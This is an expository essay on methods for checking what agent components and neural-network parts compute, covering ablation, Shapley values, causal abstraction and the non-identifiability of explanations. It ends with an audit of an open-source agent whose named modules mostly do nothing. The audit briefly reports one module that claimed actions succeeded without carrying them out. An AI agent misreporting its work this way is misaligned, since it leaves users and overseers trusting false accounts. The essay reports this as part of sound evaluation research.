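Separate processes may still depend on each other's output. With a better index, the bridge agent's check might reject more wrong drafts only because it has better pages to compare them with. For such cases, Sternberg advises measuring the operation itself and not the material it receives. The engineer could save a set of drafts and pages and give that same set to the check before and after changing the index.

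Often one can measure only the agent's overall success rate, which depends on several processes, so one has to know how their contributions combine. *Parallel effects of memory set activation and search on timing* treats the probability of success in a two-step memory task as the probability of completing the first step times the probability of completing the second once the first is done. The durations of successive steps can therefore add while their probabilities of success multiply.

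Suppose the bridge agent finds the right page half the time and, when it does, reads off the right answer half the time. Its success rate is 25%. Raising either probability to 80% brings the success rate to 40%, and raising both brings it to 64%. The interaction is 64 − 40 − 40 + 25 = 9 percentage points, even though neither improvement affected the other step. Each one multiplied the success rate by 1.6. An interaction in success rates is therefore not enough to show that two functions are entangled. The effects of the improvements can also fail to multiply even when the functions are separate, for example if the questions that are hard to search for also have answers that are hard to read off the page.

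### Switching components on and off

Someone with access to a scaffold can test its components directly, by running the agent with every combination of them switched on or off. This is a factorial ablation. With two components there are four combinations. Suppose the agent scores 0.20 with neither component, 0.30 with either one, and 0.35 with both. The interaction is

0.35 − 0.30 − 0.30 + 0.20 = −0.05.

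The components partly duplicate each other, so together they add less than the sum of what each adds alone.

Removing one component at a time from the full agent takes less work. In this case, each removal lowers performance by 0.05, which suggests that the pair contributes 0.10, but removing both lowers it by 0.15. Adding one component at a time to the bare agent overestimates the pair's contribution instead, since each addition raises performance by 0.10, for a total of 0.20.

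The Shapley value, which comes from the mathematics of cooperative games, avoids this by averaging over every order in which the components could be added. For component *i* in a set *N* of components, it is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (|*N*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*N*|! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ].

The sum covers every set *S* of components that leaves out *i*, including the empty set. |*S*| is the number of components in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the agent's score with only those components. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*, and the second is what *i* adds to *S*. With two components, each order has a weight of one half. Either component adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.05 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.075. The two values sum to 0.15, the gain from having both.

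This average can conceal how the components work together, as three invented agents show.

| Relation between the components | Neither | Either one | Both | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They partly duplicate each other | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.075 | −0.05 |
| They contribute independently | 0.20 | 0.275 | 0.35 | 0.075 | 0 |
| Each is useless without the other | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.075 | +0.15 |

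All three of these agents have the same Shapley values, so someone deciding whether to drop a component couldn't use those values to work out which agent they had. It is better to report the interactions or the full set of scores as well.

### An experiment with five components

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, ran a factorial ablation on five common components of agents: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each component was a block of text, a few hundred characters long, in the model's instructions. The planning block told the model to plan its information-gathering before each action. The tool-use block described commands for searching, looking up a keyword and submitting an answer. The five blocks can be combined in 32 ways, including the agent with none of them.

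The agents answered questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from more than one source, and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. HotpotQA scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how much an answer's wording overlaps with the correct answer, while GSM8K scores are the share of correct answers. Each agent could take at most four steps.

Liu tested all 32 combinations with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model with 8 billion weights, on 100 questions from each benchmark. Liu also tested all 32 with the 70-billion-weight version, but only on HotpotQA, and tested selected combinations with two small Qwen2.5 models and Claude Haiku 4.5. For the 8B model on HotpotQA, Liu also ran 16 combinations with ten random seeds. The study covered 118 configurations and more than 32,000 evaluations in total. These are the Shapley values for the 8B model.

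| Component | HotpotQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

Planning made the agent worse on average. The 95% interval for its effect on HotpotQA ran from −0.055 to −0.003, and the 32 individual scores show that adding the planning block lowered the result in 15 of 16 cases. But removing it from the full agent barely changed the score, from 0.210 to 0.213. An engineer who only removed components one at a time would probably have thought the planning block harmless.

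On HotpotQA, the best agent had only tool use. It averaged 0.233 over ten seeds, against 0.177 for the agent with all five components, and scored higher on eight of the ten. On GSM8K, the best agent combined tool use, structured reasoning and reflection. It scored 0.430, against 0.240 for all five components and 0.220 for tool use alone.

The HotpotQA comparison is more convincing than the GSM8K one. The GSM8K result comes from a single seed, and the best of 32 combinations probably owes part of its score to luck. The same problem affects Liu's broadest claim, that some smaller combination did at least as well as the full agent in each of the six pairings of model and benchmark. With 31 smaller combinations, the best one would usually beat the full agent by chance even if no component made any difference.

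Planning's Shapley value on HotpotQA, −0.029, is also a rough estimate because it comes from a single run. In that run, adding planning to tool use lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.204. Over ten seeds, the average fell only from 0.233 to 0.222, which Liu couldn't distinguish from chance. The drop was larger when structured reasoning was also present, from 0.215 to 0.181, so planning probably did harm this small model in some combinations.

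The evidence about interactions is less clear. In the single run, structured reasoning lowered the score when Liu added it to tool use alone, but raised it from 0.160 to 0.254 when planning and reflection were also present. Liu reports many reversals of this kind, but none of the 20 largest is significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The combination that scored 0.254 averaged only 0.170 over ten seeds.

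Liu also found that a formula with no interactions, in which each component adds or subtracts a fixed amount, accounts for 92% of the variation among the 32 HotpotQA scores. But one can calculate from the same scores that tool use alone accounts for about 86%, so the formula's success is weak evidence that the other four components hardly interact.

Liu's results don't fit the paper's warning against building an agent by adding one component at a time. The warning rests on the claim that every single addition to tool use lowers the GSM8K score, but in Liu's table, adding reflection raises it from 0.220 to 0.330, and then adding structured reasoning gives the best agent, at 0.430.

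### Replacing modules instead of removing them

Some components are hard to remove. An agent that can't choose actions can't do anything, so its score reveals little. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced modules instead of removing them. Their benchmark, CapaBench, uses an agent with four modules, for planning, reasoning, action and reflection, each a language model with its own instructions. In the baseline agent, a small model called Llama 3 8B runs all four. For each test model, they ran all 16 ways of assigning either the baseline or the test model to each module, and calculated Shapley values from the success rates. They tested nine models on more than 1,500 tasks, which included shopping, booking tickets, proving theorems and controlling robots.

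| | Liu | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | A block of instructions is present or absent | A test model or Llama 3 8B runs the module |
| Baseline | An agent with none of the five blocks | An agent with all four modules run by Llama 3 8B |
| A positive value means | The block helps on average | The test model does better in that module than Llama 3 8B |
| A value near zero means | The block makes little difference on average | The test model gains little over Llama 3 8B there |

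This difference matters for reflection, whose value was close to zero in most of CapaBench. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model often can't find the cause of its own mistakes without further information. That may be true, but their experiment never removed reflection. A value of zero could equally mean that reflection is useful but Llama 3 8B does it about as well as the test model.

Replacing modules showed that their values depend strongly on the task. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the test model, action had a value of 0.660 in theorem proving and reasoning only 0.057. In command-line tasks, reasoning had a value of 0.458 and action 0.071. Evidence other than success rates also gave the values some support. On algebra problems, they correlated with another model's ratings of individual steps (0.81 for planning, 0.77 for reasoning and 0.67 for action).

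Yang and colleagues also used the values to choose the best model for each module, then combined those models into agents. In four of the seven task areas, the combined agent beat every agent that used one test model throughout, and in two it equalled the best of them. In the seventh, mathematics, it scored 83.8%, while Qwen2.5 running all four modules scored 86.6%. Choosing the best model for each module doesn't guarantee the best agent, perhaps because a module works better with some modules than with others.

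### What a component's value depends on

A Shapley value is an average over the combinations that someone tested, so it describes a component only in a particular agent doing a particular task. In Liu's single runs on HotpotQA, adding reflection to tool use lowered the 8B model's score by 0.072 and raised the 70B model's by the same amount. The choice of components hardly mattered for Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 0.396 with tool use alone and 0.398 with all five. So although planning instructions harmed Llama 3.1 8B, they might not harm a stronger model.

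The wording of the instructions also affects the results. When Liu paraphrased them, tool use alone still beat the full agent in all three versions, but the ranking of the six combinations tested changed considerably. The choice of baseline model had a similar effect in CapaBench. When Yang and colleagues replaced Llama 3 8B with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the baseline for the robot tasks, 92% of the pairs of test models kept their order for reasoning, but only 58% did for reflection, where chance would give about 50%.

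The components' names can also be misleading. Liu's planning block contains an instruction to plan, but the model may plan without it. The structured-reasoning block contains instructions to identify gaps in the evidence and the next step, and the reflection block contains an instruction to consider whether to search differently, so both also encourage planning. The value of −0.029 is the effect of one piece of text, and planning itself may have been useful throughout. The tool-use block contains the command for submitting an answer. Liu acknowledges that agents without the block lacked this command, so part of the value of tool use comes from being able to submit an answer at all.

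CapaBench has the same difficulty. In the shopping tasks, the planning module writes a plan at the start, but the reasoning module works out what to do next on every turn, which is arguably planning too. The action module's instructions allow it to depart from that reasoning if it is confident of a better choice. A strong model in the action module might then do some planning that CapaBench would credit to "action". Finding out where the planning happens requires examining what each module computes, or altering its internal state during a run.

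### Disabling transistors in a known chip

Would ablation work better if one could disable every component separately and observe the results without random variation? Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried this on the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and video game consoles. Engineers fully understand its design, and the experiment used a simulation that reproduced each of its 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and each time tried to start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They counted a game as lost if the system failed to draw its first frame.

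| Effect of disabling the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games lost | 1,560 |
| Two games lost | 200 |
| One game lost | 186 |
| No game lost | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

The chip has no parts for particular games, though someone who didn't know the design might conclude from the 186 transistors that it does. If disabling one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and disabling another stops only Space Invaders, the pair even forms a double dissociation. But the transistors make up simple circuits that any program can use, such as ones that add two numbers. A transistor may matter to only one of the three games because only that game happened to need a certain operation while starting up, though a game outside the three might need it too.

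The 1,565 transistors that had no effect when disabled are just as easy to misread. The experiment tested only whether a game drew its first frame, so a transistor that matters later in the game would look unnecessary. Disabling one transistor at a time also can't reveal when either of two transistors is enough, because the chip keeps working until both are disabled.

The main problem was the choice of behaviour. Starting a game uses many of the chip's functions at once, so an experimenter can't tell from a failed start which function was lost. Jonas and Kording suggest that the results would have meant more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one piece of arithmetic. They add that knowing such chips contain adders would have helped, because they could then have looked for them. For the bridge agent, this would mean giving it a fixed set of drafts with known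 errors to check, and disabling one component at a time while it checks them. The experimenter would have to suspect in advance that the agent has a separate checking function, and the test could then show which components that function needs.

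## When does a system carry out a given functional description?

Saying that the bridge agent plans, searches, checks and stops requires matching those words to events inside it. Searching is easy to match, because a separate program runs whenever the agent searches. But a neural network has only long lists of activations, the numbers its neurons pass to one another, and somebody has to supply a rule for translating them into the steps of the description. If any rule is acceptable, the description fits almost every object. Philosophers noticed this problem decades ago, and researchers who study how neural networks work internally have recently run into it again.

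### The triviality argument

In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that any ordinary physical object, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a list of states and rules for moving between them.

Suppose the bridge agent answers a question in six one-second steps: plan, search, check, search, check, stop. During the same six seconds, a rock warms in the sun and passes through six slightly different physical states, *r*₁ to *r*₆. Now define "planning" as being in *r*₁, "searching" as being in *r*₂ or *r*₄, "checking" as being in *r*₃ or *r*₅, and "stopping" as being in *r*₆. Under these definitions, the rock has carried out the same steps as the agent, in the same order. This works for any object that is never in exactly the same state twice, and Putnam thought that was true of any object exposed to outside influences.

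John Searle argued similarly in 1992 that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules must have the same structure as the program. Both philosophers were attacking the view that having a mind is a matter of running the right program. If they were right, the claim that an agent plans would also be empty, because it would be equally true of the agent's power cable.

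### Chalmers's reply

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that Putnam's rule matches only what the rock actually did. A description of the bridge agent also covers what the agent would have done in other circumstances. For example, it would have stopped after the third second if the first check had passed. The rule matches no physical state of the rock to a passed check, so nothing about the rock corresponds to this part of the description.

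Covering such cases is necessary but not enough. Chalmers showed that an object with a reliable clock and a dial could still implement any automaton without inputs. Each dial setting starts the object on a different series of states, and we can label each series to match what the automaton would do from a different starting point.

He therefore also required the mapping to respect the description's internal structure. In what he called a combinatorial state automaton, a state is a list of values instead of a single label. For the bridge agent, the list might give the current step of the plan, the page it has found, the year in its draft and the result of its check. Each value must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and those parts must affect one another as the rules describe. For example, changing only the part that holds the result of the check must change whether the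 agent stops. The clock and the dial have no parts that interact like this.

### Testing a description by swapping states

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) makes this reply more precise by treating both the description and the system as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from the values of other variables. Intervening on a variable means overriding its rule and setting its value directly.

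The description is a causal abstraction of the system if intervening and translating give the same result in either order:

τ(Run(*L* after *i*)) = Run(*H* after ω(*i*)).

Here *L* is the system, *H* is the description, and *i* is an intervention on the system. The function τ translates the system's states into values of the description's variables, and ω translates interventions. The rule for translating internal states is often called an alignment map.

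Suppose a network adds three numbers, and somebody proposes that it computes (*a* + *b*) + *c*, with a certain group of neurons holding the intermediate variable *S* = *a* + *b*. An experimenter runs the network on 4, 5, 6 and records the group's activations, which should represent 9. The experimenter then runs the network on 1, 2, 3, but replaces the group's activations with the recorded ones before the network finishes. This replacement is called an interchange intervention. Without it, the network would output 6. With it, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12.

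An output of 12 is consistent with the proposal but doesn't establish it. Each number in the first run is three more than its counterpart in the second, so a group that held *b* + *c* or *a* + *c* would also produce 12. Taking the activations from a run on 7, 1, 5 instead would distinguish these possibilities.

| What the group really holds | Output with activations from 4, 5, 6 | Output with activations from 7, 1, 5 |
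|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 11 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 7 |
| *a* + *c* | 12 | 14 |
| The complete total | 15 | 13 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore repeat the test with many pairs of runs and report the interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), which is the share of pairs for which the network's output is the one the description predicts. In slightly simpler notation than that of Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, the formula is

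IIA = (1/*n*²) Σₓ Σᵧ 1[ *A*(*x*; *S* ← *S*(*y*)) = *N*(*x*; *G* ← *G*(*y*)) ].

There are *n* possible inputs. The experimenter alters the run on input *x* by inserting a value from the run on input *y*. *A* is the description's output when *S* takes its value from the run on *y*, and *N* is the network's output when the group of neurons *G* takes its values from the run on *y*. The bracket is 1 if *A* and *N* are equal and 0 otherwise.

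If the three numbers are digits from 0 to 9, there are a thousand inputs and a million pairs of inputs. A group that holds *a* + *b* scores 1, while a group that holds *b* + *c* scores only 0.067, because the second group produces the predicted output only when *a* − *c* is the same in both runs. Most networks have too many inputs to test every pair, so researchers use a random sample.

The variable *S* may share all its neurons with other variables. Suppose the network has two neurons, *u* = *S* + 2*c* and *v* = *S* − *c*, and outputs (2*u* + *v*)/3, which equals *S* + *c*.

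| Run | *u* | *v* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6 | 21 | 3 | 15 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| 1, 2, 3 with *u* from the first run | 21 | 0 | 14 |
| 1, 2, 3 with *v* from the first run | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| 1, 2, 3 with *S* from the first run | 15 | 6 | 12 |

Swapping either neuron gives the wrong output. But (*u* + 2*v*)/3 always equals *S*, and (*u* − *v*)/3 always equals *c*. The experimenter can use these formulas to translate the activations into *S* and *c*, change *S* from 3 to 9, leave *c* alone, and translate back. The output is then 12, as the description predicts.

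Real networks often need a translation of this kind. In 2024, Geiger and another group of colleagues studied a network trained on a task that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of objects, and the right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. They proposed that the network first computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. They could not find sets of neurons that held these results, but they found both after rotating the activations, a linear translation like the one above.

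Geiger and colleagues build this step into their definition, which says that a system implements a computation if the computation is a causal abstraction of the system under some translation from an allowed class. The definition leaves open which translations to allow, and that choice strongly affects which computations a system counts as implementing.

### What an unrestricted map can do

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if every translation is allowed, one can align any algorithm perfectly with any deep network that meets five conditions:

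- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could put them in a numbered list. Texts and digital images are countable.
- Every layer of the network keeps different inputs distinct, so no two inputs produce the same activations there.
- At every layer, for each possible output, some pattern of activations would lead to it.
- The algorithm fits into the network, with a neuron for each of its variables, in the right order, and at least one spare neuron in each layer.
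- The network already gives the right outputs for the task.

The second condition explains much of the result. If a layer's activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can work like a lookup table. It uses the activations to look up the value that the algorithm's variable should have for that input, and assigns that value to one of its coordinates. When an experimenter changes the value, the map has to translate back into activations. By the third condition, some activations lead to the output that the algorithm requires, and whoever constructs the map can choose those. An adding network that had merely memorised every total could therefore pass as computing (*a* + *b*) + *c*, and equally well as computing *a* + (*b* + *c*).

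This is harder to dismiss than Putnam's rock, because the match holds under every interchange intervention and so covers runs that never took place. It also gives each variable its own coordinate. Chalmers might object that these coordinates are not separate physical parts. But that objection would also exclude the matching network, whose verdicts weren't separate physical parts either, and few researchers would want to exclude it.

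A map could exist in theory and still be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues tried to find such maps. They used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a map until the swaps produce the outputs the algorithm predicts. They then measured accuracy on new pairs of inputs. They compared three types of map: one that uses the neurons as they are, a linear one, and a non-linear one that is a reversible neural network.

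The first task was the one with two pairs of objects. The network had three layers of 16 neurons and gave the right answer more than 99% of the time. With linear maps, the algorithm that computes both verdicts scored much worse in the third layer than in the first, which would normally suggest that the verdicts are no longer there in a usable form. With the non-linear map, the scores were close to perfect in every layer. In the best of five attempts, the most complicated map also scored more than 80% on an untrained network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

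The second task was closer to ordinary language. After a text such as "Ana and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to", the right continuation is "Ana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia models, a family of open language models, with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two largest sizes learned the task, but the non-linear map aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size.

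These results go beyond the theorem, because a random network doesn't meet the fifth condition. Such a network can't do the task, so a high score can't mean that it carries out the algorithm, and the map must have supplied what the network lacked.

In the first task, Sutter and colleagues also tested an algorithm in which the network copies the first object and later works out everything else from it. Its score stayed near 50% with all three types of map. The non-linear map could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly, but not 1.28 million, so it was probably too small to represent the very complicated map that the theorem guarantees. The non-linear map succeeded with the other two algorithms, so Geiger and colleagues' statement that the required interventions "could not even be learned" is true only of this one.

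### Three ways to restrict the map

One remedy is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this restriction, using networks they had trained to follow a known algorithm. The networks saw three pairs of objects and had to answer "yes" if the middle pair matched and at least one of the other two did. Two algorithms for this task always give the same answer. One checks whether the first and middle pairs both match, checks whether the middle and last pairs both match, and answers "yes" if either check succeeds. The other checks whether at least one outer pair matches, then whether the middle pair does.

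| Algorithm built into the network | Its score with a linear map | Score of the other algorithm with a linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Two combinations, then "either" | About 1 | About 0.75 |
| Outer pairs, then the middle pair | About 1 | About 0.65 |

The linear map identified the right algorithm both times, while the non-linear map gave both algorithms almost the same score. However, the training had put each variable in its own neurons, which is the easiest arrangement for a linear map to find. The experiment shows that linear maps work when a network stores its variables linearly, but not that networks normally do so.

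Researchers disagree about whether neural networks represent variables linearly. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols have used a clearly non-linear code, in which the direction of a group of activations gives the symbol and its size gives the position. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Sutter and colleagues count the circle as evidence against the linear view, whereas Geiger and colleagues cite the same research as showing linear features with more than one dimension, so they disagree partly about what "linear" means. Geiger and colleagues also report that nobody has yet found a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. They still expect researchers will have to deal with more complicated arrangements, and refer to 2026 papers by Karkada and colleagues and by Wurgaft and colleagues.

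Another remedy is to prefer simple maps without insisting on linear ones. For the largest Pythia model, an eight-layer non-linear map gave nearly perfect scores throughout training, while one- and two-layer maps did so only after enough training. The linear map's scores followed the model's own improvement at the task most closely. These results don't establish that the model gradually acquired the algorithm, because Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much accuracy should make up for a more complicated map. Researchers debated the same trade-off in the 2010s and early 2020s for probes, small programs trained to read information out of a network, and never settled it. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task, so the map may have learned part of the task too.

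The third remedy is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to find it. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even the complicated map failed on the random 410-million-weight model. On the trained model, the complicated map still scored perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. This seems the most promising of the three remedies, because it separated a model that could do the task from one that couldn't, and it did so without assuming how either model stores information.

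Testing a map on new inputs isn't sufficient. In the experiment with three pairs, the accuracy scores also came from new inputs, but with the non-linear map they still didn't distinguish the right algorithm from the wrong one. Such a test can reveal that a map has memorised its examples, but it may not reveal that the map has learned to carry out the algorithm itself.

### Implementing an algorithm and being explained by it

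In response to the theorem, Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that a system implements an algorithm whenever some translation, however strange, makes the results of the swaps match the algorithm's. But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much.

They illustrate the difference with another circuit for the task with two pairs. One part of this circuit records whether the first pair matches. A second part looks at all four objects and computes the final answer directly, and the output copies it. No part records whether the second pair matches, but one can work it out from the other two results. The second pair matches exactly when the first pair matches and the final answer is "yes", or the first pair doesn't match and the answer is "no". A translation based on this rule turns the circuit into the algorithm that computes two verdicts and compares them. But to change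 the verdict on the first pair alone, an experimenter has to rewire the second part so that it looks only at the second pair. Many people would deny that this circuit really uses the two-verdict algorithm. On the account of Geiger and colleagues, it implements the algorithm, but saying so may not be a good explanation.

Their main argument for such a generous definition is that an experimenter can use the translation to make the system do whatever the algorithm would do after any change to the algorithm's variables. This is less persuasive for the lookup-table maps. Someone who sets a variable through such a map has in effect worked out the desired output and then found activations that produce it, so they could have steered the network just as well by choosing the output directly.

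According to Geiger and colleagues, a good explanation also predicts what a system will do in unobserved cases. Suppose a child does well on the task with pairs of shapes and faces. If the child is computing two verdicts and comparing them, the child should also succeed with arrows that point up or down, provided the child can tell the directions apart. If the child fails, the first test wasn't measuring the ability it seemed to measure. In a 2025 study, Huang and colleagues used linear maps to locate variables in language models that helped predict whether the models would answer correctly on altered versions of a task, such as a question with prices in Turkish lira.

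Such predictions work only if the system applies the same algorithm to new inputs on its own. Geiger and colleagues think this is likely only if the variables are native to how the system works. They don't define "native", and they expect the right restrictions to differ between brains and artificial networks and from task to task. Their account therefore explains why some maps are better than others, but it doesn't provide a way to test them before seeing how well the predictions turn out.

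The same reasoning helps with systems that carry out a description imperfectly. Suppose the bridge agent's check catches every wrong year unless the page gives it in Roman numerals. We could say that the agent checks years and sometimes makes a mistake, or that it flawlessly carries out a different function, checking years written in ordinary digits. The second description fits the agent's behaviour better, and under a strict definition it is the one the agent implements. But if we always chose the best-fitting description, no system could ever make a mistake. Geiger and colleagues consider two reasons for preferring the less accurate description. It may be simpler, and so more useful for prediction, and the larger system may treat the exceptions as errors and tend to correct them. For the bridge agent, the larger system might include the developers who receive complaints about wrong dates.

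### Many explanations of one small network

Sutter and colleagues found a problem with complicated maps, and Méloux and colleagues found a related one with very simple maps. The second group trained a small network to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could list its possible explanations instead of searching for one good candidate.

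They did this in two ways. The first was to look for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers on their own, and then for interpretations of each circuit. An interpretation assigns every neuron in the circuit a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", whose values match the neuron's activations. The second was to start with two candidate algorithms and look for groups of neurons that could hold each algorithm's variables with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 1.

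| Search | Explanations that passed |
|---|---|
| Circuits | 85 |
| Interpretations of those circuits | 45,543, or 535.8 per circuit on average |
| Locations for the two candidate algorithms | 159, with at least one for each algorithm |

The network's behaviour therefore didn't determine which circuit was responsible, what it computed, which algorithm the network used, or where that algorithm was. Méloux and colleagues call such explanations non-identifiable, meaning that incompatible explanations pass the same tests equally well.

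Many of the 45,543 interpretations may be similar to one another. For a second network of the same shape, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. The circuit's first neuron computes "not both" if one draws the boundary between 0 and 1 at an activation of −0.003, and "neither" if one draws it at 0.321. The neuron apparently has three levels of activation, one each for zero, one and two inputs equal to 1. The neuron next to it behaves the same way. In half of the interpretations, the first neuron computes "not both" and the second "neither", and in the other half they swap roles. Perhaps both neurons count how many inputs are 1. The search couldn't find that description because it allowed each variable only two values.

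Other differences concern cases that never arise. Two of the 24 interpretations differ only in whether a neuron in the next layer computes "*A* or *B*" or copies *A*, where *A* is "not both" and *B* is "neither". The two operations give different results only if *A* is 0 and *B* is 1, which can't happen in an ordinary run because both inputs would have to be 1 and also both be 0. Chalmers's requirement that a mapping also cover states that did not occur applies here. Taking the activation of the neuron that computes *A* from a run on 1, 1 and inserting it into a run on 0, 0 would create the missing combination and could show which operation the next neuron performs.

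Interventions reduce the number of explanations, but can still leave more than one. For the second network, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 logical formulas for "exclusive or", and only four had a location that passed the interchange test. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of locations rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one location, and none had exactly one interpretation. These numbers fell when networks were trained to compute more operations at once, up to about four, presumably because less of the network was left unused.

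It is uncertain how far this applies to large models. A network with only four possible inputs can't be tested on new ones, apart from added noise, so the restriction that worked best for Sutter and colleagues can hardly be used on it. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may differ from their toy networks, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should show why.

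### Does there have to be one right answer?

Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. Chao reached a similar conclusion about phonemes. Méloux and colleagues consider treating explanations of networks the same way. An explanation would be good enough if it let people predict and control the network, even if other explanations did so equally well.

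If the explanations agree about every run and every intervention, the choice between them is only a matter of convenience, as with two lists of an agent's functions. But networks can learn to compute the same function by different algorithms, so which algorithm a given network uses can be a real question, and misidentifying it may lead to wrong predictions about how the network handles unfamiliar inputs.

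An explanation can also be good for control but bad for prediction. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues pointed out that inserting a state can change a network's output as expected by activating a pathway that is normally dormant. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024, arguing partly that the resulting explanation still supports prediction and manipulation. This may be a sufficient answer for someone who wants to steer the network, but not for someone who wants to know how it produced its output before the intervention, because the dormant pathway played no part in that.

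If uniqueness does matter, choosing the explanation with the fewest parts is not enough to achieve it. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, this rule still left more than one explanation, and they doubt that an entirely different explanation should be rejected for having one extra neuron. They suggest testing each explanation against several criteria instead of one, and requiring evidence that the parts of the network it leaves out don't affect the behaviour.

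How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Suppose an engineer finds a group of neurons in the bridge agent's language model that seems to record whether a draft has passed its check. If the engineer only wants to make the agent search again, it is enough that changing this group reliably has that effect, even if changing other groups would too. But if the engineer wants to remove the model's ability to approve its own drafts, a second group that does the same job could preserve that ability. The engineer then needs evidence that no other group can do the job, which is much harder to get than evidence that the first group can.

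## Do the modules in assembled agents do what their names say?

Reading a scaffold's code can show whether a module does what its name suggests, but people often rely on the name alone. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, checked the module names in one open-source agent, which they don't identify. The agent is built around a language model and has 25 modules named after mechanisms from psychology and neuroscience, such as "theory of mind", "causal reasoning" and "global workspace".

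### An audit of 25 modules

The audit asked four questions about each module:

1. What is its core computation?
2. Is that computation a real algorithm, a table of rules, a simple shortcut with a grander name, an unfinished placeholder, or something that doesn't fit the name at all?
3. Does the value it computes reach any output?
4. Does it have side effects?

To answer the third question, the auditors traced calls through the production code, the code that runs when someone uses the agent. A value counted only if it affected control flow (what the agent does next) or the content that the agent returns. Logging the value or adding a decorative label to a reply was not enough. Cummins's definition of a function also requires both the ability and a contribution to what the agent does.

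| What happened to the module's computation | Number of modules |
|---|---|
| It reached no production output | 18 |
| It reached the output only as decoration or unused metadata | 4 |
| The agent computed it and then discarded it | 1 |
| The module reported actions as successful without carrying them out | 1 |
| The module called the language model but left its own seven results out of the request | 1 |

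None of the 25 modules influenced control flow. Some did not compute what their names suggest. The causal reasoning module inferred the direction of causation from the sign of a correlation, and it was right half the time, no better than chance. The self-awareness module estimated uncertainty by choosing at random. Other modules did real computation that went unused. For example, the neuromodulation module calculated a weighted sum of its signals, but the production code had nowhere to use the result.

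A module can also change an agent's behaviour without performing its named function. Whenever the "holographic memory" module stored something, it reset the random-number generator that the whole program shared, which changed the result of a coin flip in an unrelated module. Someone who removed the memory module and saw a difference might wrongly conclude that the agent had been using its memory.

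Chen and colleagues describe three kinds of idle wiring, in which modules look connected but contribute nothing:

- **Connected but never called.** The "thalamic filter", named after a brain region that relays sensory signals, has connections to four other modules and never calls any of them.
- **Called but inert.** A module for coordinating two "hemispheres" has a broadcast function that contains only an instruction to do nothing. Its balance setting also came out at 0.5 for all five inputs tried.
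- **Called but content-blind.** The global workspace runs and returns a score, but it never reads the content of the other modules.

A profiler, a tool that records which code a program executes, would show the inert and content-blind modules running normally.

### Experiments and repairs

Chen and colleagues then ran experiments on 11 of the modules and on one module from a second agent. They wrote down 61 criteria before collecting the data, a practice called pre-registration. The results confirmed 53 criteria, falsified five, partly settled two and were ambiguous on one. No experiment contradicted a verdict from reading the code. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that most of the defects were already visible in the code, so the high rate of confirmation isn't surprising.

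The planning module contained a real search algorithm, but it couldn't solve the example in its own documentation, which was to reduce a complexity score from 12 to 5. It stopped at 7 because a check compared the accumulated cost with a limit on the number of steps. It solved only one of 36 test tasks, a success rate of 0.028. Chen and colleagues had predicted that one round of repairs would raise the rate to 1.000. Fixing four defects raised it only to 0.639, and fixing a fifth raised it to 1.000.

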